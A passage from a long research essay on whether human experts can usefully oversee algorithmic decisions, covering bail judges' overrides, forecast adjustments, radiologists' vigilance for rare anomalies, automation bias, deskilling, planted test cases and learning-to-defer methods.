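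Some of their advice is too much for one person to follow, however. They want clinicians to flag models that begin to systematically overestimate or underestimate risk, for example because a new treatment has become standard. A doctor can report that most of her patients now take statins, which lower the risk of heart disease. But the committee is better placed to judge whether the model now overestimates that risk, because that is a question about rates.

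They also tell clinicians to note when a model conflicts with their own judgment. A single conflict is weak evidence that the model is wrong, since most of the radiologist's disagreements with the software were her own mistakes. The number of disagreements is more useful. On the earlier figures, she disagrees with the software on 114 scans in 1,000 when it is wrong on 20. If its errors triple to 60, she will disagree on about 142. The hospital would need about 850 scans to detect that increase reliably, but it could do so without waiting for any diagnoses.

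Someone has to record and count the disagreements. In Allegheny County, hotline workers went against many of the wrong scores, but the fault lasted until February 2019.

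## When experts overrule a good system at work, are they right?

Courts, employers and shops have years of records of staff overruling software. If staff do this only when they spot an anomaly, overrides should be uncommon and should usually turn out better than the system's recommendations.

The second point is hard to check because an override often hides the evidence that would show whether it was right. If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody learns what he would have done if released. This is called the selection problem. Suppose an algorithm gives 1,000 defendants low risk scores. Judges release 900 of them, and 90 of those miss court or are arrested again. The judges jail the other 100, of whom 40 would have done the same if released. Releasing all 1,000 would have led to 130 failures, or 13%. The court's records cover only the 900 who were released,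 whose failure rate is 10%, so they make the algorithm look better than it is. If the judges had mostly jailed harmless people, the records would make it look worse than it is.

### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025) avoids this problem because the court it studied assigned bail cases to judges more or less at random. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, and recommended jail for those with the highest score for a new arrest. By law, judges were to consider only these two risks, which the researchers call misconduct.

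Judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain, so they were clearly not reserving overrides for rare exceptions. The pretrial officers who prepared the reports proposed departing from the algorithm in only about 8% of cases.

Cases went to whichever judge was on duty, so judges who worked similar shifts saw a similar mix of defendants. Some released nearly everyone below a given score, and their records give a rough estimate of what would happen if the court followed the algorithm at that cut-off. For a range of cut-offs, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, and extended a line through the points to a release rate of 100%. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, so that a judge wouldn't count as less accurate just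 because she was more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

Without the random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, because the jailed defendants might all have behaved well if released, or all badly. The random assignment let the researchers narrow this to an estimate of 90%. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates.

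The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. About 15.9% of the people judges released missed court or were arrested, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Those figures imply a rate of only about 9% among the people in jail, so the judges were jailing people who were safer than those they let go. These estimates are shaky. An error of one point in the 14.7% would move the 9% by about six points, and the margin of error on the 69% is wide enough that the true share could be under half. The 90% figure is firmer, and it hardly changed when the researchers used other methods or counted only some kinds of misconduct.

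### The judges who beat the algorithm

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The researchers compared the judges who seemed likely to be good with the rest, and found that both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also trained a model to imitate each group's decisions, using only the facts the original algorithm had. The better judges were more accurate than the model that imitated them, so they were probably using relevant information that it lacked. The worse judges were less accurate than the model that imitated them, which suggests that whatever else they considered was mostly noise.

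In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to race and other demographic factors. The worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the warnings that pretrial officers had added to the report. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the worse judges jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, and misconduct did not measurably change.

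The judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Much of the extra information was therefore available to all of them in writing, and the better judges seem to have been better at picking out what mattered.

A court would struggle to let only good judges override the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. The "high-skill" group includes every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it probably contains some who did worse. Skill did persist to some extent. A judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the first half of her cases was on average 0.69 points above it in the second half. But years of experience did not predict skill, and the only background that did was police work. Judges with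 that background were less likely to be in the high-skill group.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result for algorithms from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received an algorithm's recommendation in randomly selected cases. The recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. The two courts used different algorithms and the studies used different methods, so both results could be right. A court can't assume that its algorithm is better than its judges just because another city's was.

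### Probation officers and hiring managers

US federal probation officers use a risk score to decide how closely to supervise people after prison. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) found that officers changed the risk level in about one case in ten, nearly always upwards. The people they moved up were later arrested at about the rate the original level predicted, so the overrides made the classification less accurate.

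Everyone in this study was at liberty, so their outcomes are known. But closer supervision after an override may have prevented some arrests, which would make a correct override look like a mistake. Some overrides followed federal policy, which allows officers to move whole groups, such as sex offenders, to a higher level, so those overrides are weak evidence of how well officers judge individuals.

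Employers face the same selection problem as courts, because they never see how a rejected applicant would have done. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired people for routine service work similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. A test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst), and managers could ignore it. They counted an exception whenever a manager passed over an applicant to hire one with a lower rating. They judged hiring decisions mainly by how long hires stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and firms had paid for weeks of training.

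Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in a manager's exception rate was associated with job tenures that were 6% to 7% shorter. Introducing the test lengthened tenures by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above it.

This could happen even if the managers were right, for instance if those who made many exceptions had unusually weak green applicants to choose from. The researchers therefore looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired in a later one. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though this estimate is imprecise. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired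 ahead of them.

Among all hires who had left, greens had stayed 11% longer than yellows. The smaller gap of 4% may mean that managers knew something about the yellows they chose, but not enough to justify choosing them. The researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where the green applicant turned the job down. They found no sign that exceptions produced more output per hour, which would have been a good reason to accept shorter stays.

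### Large adjustments and small ones

Sales forecasts are easier to check, because the sales happen whether or not anyone changes the forecast. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies. Software predicted demand from past sales, and staff could adjust the figure using information the software didn't have, such as an upcoming promotion.

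Forecasters at the food company adjusted 91% of the software's figures, so most adjustments cannot have been responses to anomalies. Many adjustments were tiny, as if people wanted to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings adjusted more of the forecasts that came up early, before they got tired.

In the three companies other than the retailer, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the journal article on the same data, reports that small adjustments often reduced accuracy. Downward adjustments were much better than upward ones, more than a third of which were in the wrong direction. For example, someone might raise a forecast from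 600 to 650 when sales turn out to be 580. Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing.

They think large adjustments do better because making one takes courage, so people do it only when they have reliable information about a coming event. This is plausible, and it would make large adjustments similar to Meehl's broken-leg case, but the data don't show it directly because none of the companies kept an effective record of why staff made each change. A large adjustment also has more room to help when the software's forecast is badly wrong.

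A researcher can easily misjudge an override, as the retailer's results show. Upward adjustments by its staff raised the average error of the sales forecasts from 32% to 65%. But the staff were often estimating how much stock would keep the shops from running out, which is deliberately higher than expected sales. Nobody had checked whether their figures were good estimates of the stock needed.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), by Kesavan and Kushwaha, avoided this difficulty by measuring profit. In the experiment, a retailer of replacement car parts let its merchants override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. A likely reason for the gain is that the tool has little sales history to learn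 from when a product is new, while a merchant may know which cars are about to need the part.

Managers at the online clothing retailer Zalando can also override the prices that algorithms set for most of its products. In two field experiments there, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that some kinds of override improved the company's results and others harmed them. Fully automated pricing also has risks. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook that unsupervised algorithms priced at $23 million, and thousands of products that sold for a penny, which cost some small vendors up to £100,000. A person would have caught either mistake at once, but so would a rule that rejects any price far outside the usual range.

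The successful overrides in these records mostly involved something specific the system did not account for, such as a defendant's illness or a product with little history. Far more often, experts adjusted ordinary cases for reasons the system had already accounted for or that did not matter.

### Finding the cases where people add information

In emergency-room triage, *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) found that algorithms outperformed doctors although the doctors had information that the algorithms lacked. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, offer a way to find the cases where that information would help:

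1. Choose a family of models, such as several X-ray classifiers or all decision trees up to a certain size.
2. Sort past cases into groups within which none of these models can tell who has the condition. Formally, a group S qualifies if |Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α for every model f. X is the input, Y is the right answer, Cov is the covariance (a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together) and α is a small tolerance.
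3. Within each group, check whether the expert's answers vary with the right answers. If they do, she is using something that the models miss, either extra information or a better reading of the same image.
4. In each group, fit a simple formula that turns her answer into a prediction. If her answers carry no information there, the formula ignores them.

Suppose a group contains 100 X-rays, 50 of which show a collapsed lung, and the models can't distinguish them from the other 50. Their best prediction is a probability of 0.5 for every patient, which has an average squared error of 0.25. A radiologist says yes to 35 of the 50 collapsed lungs and to 15 of the 50 healthy ones. If the hospital predicts 0.7 when she says yes and 0.3 when she says no, the error falls to 0.21. Alur and colleagues prove that the error always falls by at least four times the squared covariance between her answers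 and the right ones, apart from a small allowance for α. Here the covariance is 0.1, so the minimum is 0.04, which is exactly how much the error fell.

They tested the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading algorithms from a public competition. Three radiologists were about as good as the algorithms at detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. But the method identified 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total, for whom all eight algorithms always predicted atelectasis. The radiologists' answers in that group correlated with the correct ones, while the algorithms' answers could not because they were the same for every patient.

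The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition. The table shows the results when each radiologist's answer replaces the algorithms'.

| | Patients with the condition identified (of 106) | Patients without it cleared (of 42) | Total right (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

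Even where the radiologists add information, letting them override the system would either gain one correct answer or lose nine. Their disagreement is more useful as a reason to look again. When the first radiologist said no, the chance that the patient had the condition fell from 72% to 49%, which is too uncertain to act on but might justify another test.

The radiologists added information on cases where all eight models agreed, probably because the models shared a weakness. The common idea of sending a person the cases on which models disagree would have missed this contribution. The test somewhat favored the radiologists, since the "right" answer was the majority view of five other radiologists, who may make similar mistakes. But they saw only the X-ray, and could have done better with the patient in front of them.

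In a second test, people looked at photographs of teams who had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each team had succeeded. A model using 33 features of the photographs was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. But within every set of photographs that shallow decision trees could not distinguish, people's guesses helped predict the outcome.

The method needs past cases with known outcomes and many cases of each kind, and Alur and colleagues point out that it assumes a stable mix of cases. A hospital can use it to learn that radiologists add information when all the algorithms give a positive result. But it can't identify a new kind of anomaly in advance, because there is no record of how radiologists did on it. The selection problem also returns in court, because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released.

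### Would feedback or a narrower job help?

Defenders of human review can reply that most of these experts got poor feedback and could override the system for almost any reason. Reviewers who learned from their mistakes, or whose job was limited to anomalies, might do much better.

The hiring managers got poor feedback because they generally did not supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues suggest telling managers how their hires turned out and linking pay to the results. Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording the reason for every adjustment and reviewing large errors without blame. In their survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded reasons, but the companies the researchers visited did not do so effectively.

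Feedback from ordinary experience can also mislead. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a judge who jails a harmless defendant never learns of her mistake. She hears only about the people she released who committed crimes, which will tend to make her stricter but not more accurate. To get useful feedback, she would need a comparison across judges, like the one in the bail study.

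More pressure doesn't seem to make reviewers' overrides better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges followed recommendations to detain much more often just before competitive elections, then returned to normal, with little change in misconduct. Fear of blame may also affect which overrides people make. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that a recommendation makes a decision less risky for the judge, who can blame the algorithm if it goes wrong. A reviewer may leave an error alone because correcting it would make her responsible.

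The evidence for giving reviewers a narrower job is more encouraging. If the three non-retail companies had banned upward adjustments and kept downward ones, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. The car-parts retailer could let merchants override the system only on growing products. But in both cases the researchers chose the limit after seeing the results, and a limit chosen that way usually works less well on new cases. Fildes and Goodwin add that most companies could not realistically ban upward adjustments, because promotions raise sales.

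No experts in these studies were told to override only anomalies. The results are therefore strong evidence against letting experts override whenever they disagree, but much weaker evidence about anomaly spotting. They do show that experts who are free to choose don't limit themselves to anomalies, so an organisation that wants this limit must set it and check whether experts keep to it.

Governments rarely ask for evidence that human oversight of algorithms works. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that most research suggests people can't reliably do the oversight these policies expect. He proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies publish evidence that their form of oversight works.

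A hospital could collect this evidence fairly cheaply. The radiologist would record a specific reason for each override, and a later test would establish the diagnosis whether she or the system was right, which avoids the selection problem. Suppose she overrides 20 scans in a year because the patient has had recent brain surgery, and is right on 15 of them. If her overrides were no better than a coin toss, she would do this well only about one time in 50, so the hospital could reasonably let her keep overriding for that reason. Collecting as many cases for a reason she gives only twice a year would take about a decade.

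## Can people stay alert for failures that are rare?

A radiologist who leaves routine scans to the software watches only for anomalies, and this gets harder as the software improves. Suppose she sees 75 scans a week, 1% of them are anomalies, and the software misreads 60% of the anomalies. She will encounter about 23 failures a year. If the developers cut that 60% to 15%, she will encounter about six, or one every two months. She then gets less practice at recognising failures, and each month without one gives her good reason to trust the software more.

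People can put in less effort when they trust a system more. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with help from an AI. Recruiters with a more accurate AI spent less time on each application and judged the applicants less accurately than recruiters with a worse one.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long patrols missed more German submarines the longer they watched their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth imitated the task in a laboratory and published the results in 1948. As Shalev describes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, volunteers watched a pointer that moved one step a second around a blank dial and reported when it took a double step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every 100 moves.

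The volunteers' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies. In many later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss came in the first 15 minutes.

Volunteers who took a half-hour break after the first half hour recovered completely. Another group, who watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call, did worse overall but improved sharply when a message after an hour encouraged them to try harder. The interruption probably helped more than the encouragement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, note that Mackworth found no benefit from urging people to be especially attentive. Warning volunteers to expect more signals at a certain time didn't help either.

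These results apply only partly to the radiologist. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a double step is gone in a second, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Mackworth's task is more like monitoring a fleet of driverless cars. Sterz and colleagues use that job to explain why they count self-control among the conditions for effective oversight. If the work is so dull that a normal person's mind is bound to wander, she can't do it effectively however much she wants to.

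### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they can look for as long as they like. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search simulated X-ray images of baggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Real targets can be rarer still. For example, only three or four in every 1,000 North American women screened for breast cancer have it.

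People miss rare targets partly because they search less. When only 2% of bags contain targets, searchers look at fewer of the objects in each bag and decide sooner that it is safe, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

### Higher threshold or lower sensitivity

A reviewer who misses more anomalies may have raised her threshold for flagging or lost sensitivity, with very different results. For the radiologist who flags 80% of anomalies and 5% of routine scans, a higher threshold is an improvement. If it rose as much as the baggage result implies (about 0.95 on the d′ scale), she would flag 46% of anomalies and 0.5% of routine scans, which is close to the best rule for her sensitivity. But if she catches 46% of anomalies because her sensitivity has fallen, and still flags 5% of routine scans, her department loses 26 correct decisions per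 10,000 scans instead of 16.

A reviewer who flags less because anomalies are rare may be adjusting sensibly. With these figures, the lower threshold for flagging is better only if a mistake on an anomaly is more than about 3.5 times as harmful as a mistake on a routine scan. A missed cancer is often much worse than a needless second look, so researchers treat the extra misses as a problem.

The evidence strongly suggests that people miss rare targets mainly because they raise their threshold for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Making targets rare raised people's thresholds by a very large amount (Hedges' g = 1.80), while sensitivity hardly changed (0.13, not clearly different from zero). The 1.80 may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen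 when journals favour striking results. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. Few of the studies used targets rarer than 1%, although many real targets are.

Researchers still disagree about what declines over a long watch. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity usually fell, but some of that fall may come from how researchers calculate d′, the measure of sensitivity. Suppose a volunteer makes no false reports on 500 ordinary items early in the session and none on another 500 late in it. The formula can't use a rate of zero, so the researcher enters half an error in 500, or 0.1%, for both periods. If the volunteer raises her threshold for reporting late in the session, her hit rate might drop from 90% to 70% while her false report rate stays at 0.1%. Her calculated d′ would then drop from 4.4 to 3.6 even though her sensitivity hadn't changed.

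Lapses are a third possibility. Someone who is daydreaming reports nothing, right or wrong, and her results can look like those of a person with a higher threshold and lower sensitivity. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis that found all three changes. Two later analyses using the same approach found reliable evidence only for a higher threshold and more lapses. Klein and Feltmate think it would be a mistake to rule out a loss of sensitivity.

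An organisation needs to know which change it is dealing with, because each has a different remedy. Telling a reviewer that misses matter more than false flags can lower her threshold, but it won't help her tell failures from correct output. A clearer display can raise her sensitivity. If her mind is wandering, she needs a break or a different task.

### A gorilla in the scan

People sometimes miss an anomaly because they are looking for something else. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, small spots that can be cancer, in five chest CT scans. They had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last scan. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that 20 of the 24 did not mention the gorilla, although they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it. Eye tracking showed that 12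 of the 20 had looked straight at it.

The gorilla result also holds for findings that matter medically. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five studies of this kind in radiology, some of which used a real medical problem. In one, *The invisible breast cancer* (2021), Lauren Williams and colleagues gave radiologists a chest scan showing a breast mass nine centimetres across. Of the 50 looking for lung nodules, 66% missed it, compared with 3% of another 30 who were looking for a wider range of abnormalities.

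This is encouraging for anomaly spotting because it suggests that a reviewer with a broad brief notices far more than one doing a narrow search. A radiologist who no longer has to hunt for small bleeds might be more likely to see the gorilla. However, *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that radiologists are trained to look for incidental findings such as a breast mass, and know what they are looking for. The study doesn't show how well a broad brief works for a problem that no radiologist has seen before.

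### Following wrong advice

A reviewer who has noticed a problem may still defer to the system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

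| Radiologists | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the advice was wrong, the most experienced radiologists resisted it about twice as often as the others, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. All three groups did about equally well when the advice was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not have told who would catch an error. The most experienced group had only five radiologists. The advice was also wrong far more often than a good product's would be, which gave the radiologists more chances to become suspicious than they would get at work.

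Generative AI seems to have a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who got sound advice scored 85%. Both groups had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered checking its answers.

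In a larger experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. Consultants without AI were right about 84% of the time, and those with it were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Because the problem was chosen as one where people were better than the AI, a reviewer who spotted that it was unusual would have done well to ignore the AI's answer.

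Both experiments used models that are now old. Newer models would probably get many of these cases right, but neither experiment suggests that people would be better at noticing the errors that remain.

### Colonoscopy after AI

Bainbridge warned that people who hand over a task lose the skill they need to check it. The study most often cited for this in medicine is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. It covers 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that started using software to highlight possible growths on the live video. The study measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, when they worked without the software. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced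 the software to 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex. But they compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could be the cause. Other researchers replied that the doctors' workload had risen sharply. The total number of colonoscopies, including those that used the software, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths.

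The results with the software switched on also raise doubts about the explanation. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below the rate before it arrived, although randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas or more hurried examinations. Three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have got used to waiting for the software to flag possible adenomas, which would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The study is a good reason to measure unaided performance after introducing AI, but it is weak evidence of how much skill people lose.

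### Planted test cases

Airports already test whether screeners are paying attention. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

Planted cases could also make people better at finding rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve detection, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. The bursts also made people raise more false alarms.

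Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the planted cases out instead. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 25 of 250 real displays. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 planted displays that all contained a T and told students afterwards where it was. Students found more of the real Ts with the planted displays than without them, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. Spreading the planted displays out worked as well as showing them in a single burst.

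But the benefit was narrow. In a second experiment, students searched for Ts and Os, and the planted displays contained one letter more often than the other. The more often a letter appeared in planted displays, the more those displays helped students find it in real ones. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the planted displays drew students' eyes towards shapes like the letter they had seen most often, rather than making them inspect more of the display or accept weaker evidence.

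Planted cases therefore probably do little to prepare people for anomalies that nobody has imagined. If a hospital plants scans of newborns, its radiologists should get better at spotting newborns, but they may pay no more attention to a kind of scan that nobody thought to plant. They might even pay less, if they start to take "anomaly" to mean the five or six kinds they see in tests. Looking for letters is very different from reading scans, though, and Wolfe's bursts did help people find guns and knives that differed from the planted ones, although these were still the same kinds of object.

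Some evidence from medicine also counts against planted cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding them to breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram.

Planted cases are more clearly useful for measurement. To make 10% of her scans anomalies, the radiologist's hospital would have to add seven or eight a week to her 75. After 13 weeks it would have about 100 results. If she had caught 80 of them, her true hit rate on cases like these would probably be between 71% and 87%. After only 20 cases, with 16 caught, the range would be 56% to 94%. The figure would still be too high if the planted scans were easier to spot than real anomalies, or if their frequency had made her more alert than usual.

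A hospital could also test how far the training carries over to new kinds of anomaly. It could plant several kinds for some months, then introduce a new kind without warning and record how many radiologists catch it the first time. This would give some evidence of how well they catch surprises, though only surprises that someone at the hospital had thought of.

### Breaks, feedback and unaided work

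Good evidence supports short shifts for tasks like Mackworth's. But if half of the decline in detection comes in the first 15 minutes, changing staff every half hour would prevent only part of it. The case for strict time limits is weaker for people who read stored images at their own pace.

Feedback reduced the decline on Mackworth's clock, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case made people's thresholds rise more when targets were rare. This makes sense, because someone who learns after nearly every scan that she was right to flag nothing will expect the next one to be ordinary. A hospital that wants its radiologist to flag more readily should perhaps tell her about the anomalies she missed rather than confirm each routine scan. Exaggerating her misses would be a mistake, because false feedback of that kind made people flag too readily in a mammography experiment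 that Caruso and colleagues describe.

Judging a case before seeing the system's output can make people stick to their first view, as the Douglas County teams did. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. On routine cases, where the system is more accurate than the reviewer, agreeing with it less often will tend to lower accuracy.

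There is little evidence that regular unaided practice prevents loss of skill. In the Polish centres, doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without the software after it arrived. If they did lose skill, that much practice wasn't enough to prevent it.

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising when an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Reviewers who have to notice failures may therefore benefit more from following what the system is doing than from occasionally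 doing the task by hand.

The radiologist could still read one scan in 20, about four a week, before seeing the software's output. That would give her some practice with ordinary scans and give the hospital a record of her unaided accuracy. But if 1% of scans are anomalies, she would see only about two a year this way, so nearly all her practice at spotting them would have to come from planted scans.

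## Should the machine or the reviewer choose which cases get human attention?

A radiologist who checks every scan for anomalies has to stay alert for something that appears in about one scan in a hundred. The hospital could instead use deferral, in which the software decides most scans and passes her only those it is unsure about. If the software defers 500 of 10,000 scans, and those include 40 of the 100 anomalies, then 8% of the scans she reads contain anomalies instead of 1%. That should help her spot them, because people miss more of what they seldom see, but nobody looks at the scans with the other 60 anomalies.

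### Deferring by confidence, or by who is likelier to be right

The simplest rule is a confidence threshold. If each deferral is as bad as c errors, the software should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. When c is 0.2, it defers every scan on which its confidence is below 80%.

A fixed penalty for passing a case to a person assumes that the person is equally good at every kind of case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of software that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment and so passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the software should answer despite its uncertainty. Their method, learning to defer, replaces the fixed penalty with the person's expected error on each case. They prove the two approaches are equivalent if that error is the same for every case.

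Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state that when only accuracy matters, the software should ideally defer a case to the expert if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the software's best answer.

The two rules can choose different cases. Suppose 1,000 scans fall into three kinds, and the software's confidence on each kind matches its accuracy. The surgery shows on the scan as a plate in the skull.

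| Kind of scan | Number | Software right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 98% | 90% |
| Faint bleed | 100 | 70% | 60% |
| Past surgery | 100 | 85% | 95% |

The software alone gets 939 scans right. If the radiologist reads every scan on which the software's confidence is below 80%, she gets the faint bleeds, and the total falls to 929. Raising the threshold to 90% sends her the surgery scans too, and the total returns to 939. Learned deferral sends her only the surgery scans, and the total rises to 949. No confidence threshold could send her the surgery scans without the faint bleeds, because the software is less confident about the faint bleeds.

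To learn the rule, Mozannar and Sontag use past cases that record both the right answer and the expert's answer, and add "defer" to the software's list of categories. On each case, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −ln p(right answer) − ln p(defer)

The second term counts only when the expert was right, so training raises the probability of "defer" on the kinds of case she handles well. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the probabilities for a typical surgery scan would settle at 0.44 (0.85/1.95) for the software's best answer and 0.49 (0.95/1.95) for "defer". "Defer" is higher, so the radiologist gets the scan.

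A developer could instead train the software first, estimate the expert's accuracy separately and compare it with the software's. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the software is too simple to learn everything. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. Software trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly, while software trained together with the deferral rule leaves the larger group to the expert and learns the smaller one.

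Some later versions add a penalty for using the expert's time, as *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) does. Others choose among several experts, and in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) these may be people or other models. If the penalty for the radiologist's time were 0.05 errors per scan, the software would still send her the surgery scans, where her advantage is 0.10, but at a penalty of 0.12 it would send her nothing.

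All these methods need records of the expert's performance on each kind of case. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain, and Mozannar and Sontag also relied largely on simulated experts. A hospital whose radiologists have read only two newborns' scans cannot estimate how well they read such scans. Once the software is in use, the hospital also stops collecting records of how radiologists do on the scans the software handles itself.

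The software also cannot defer a scan because of a fact it never receives. It can learn that the radiologist does better on scans that show a plate in the skull, but it cannot learn that this patient's notes mention a new blood thinner. Mozannar and Sontag recognise that deciding when to defer is hard if the expert has information the software lacks. Meehl's broken leg is an example.

### People choosing against software choosing

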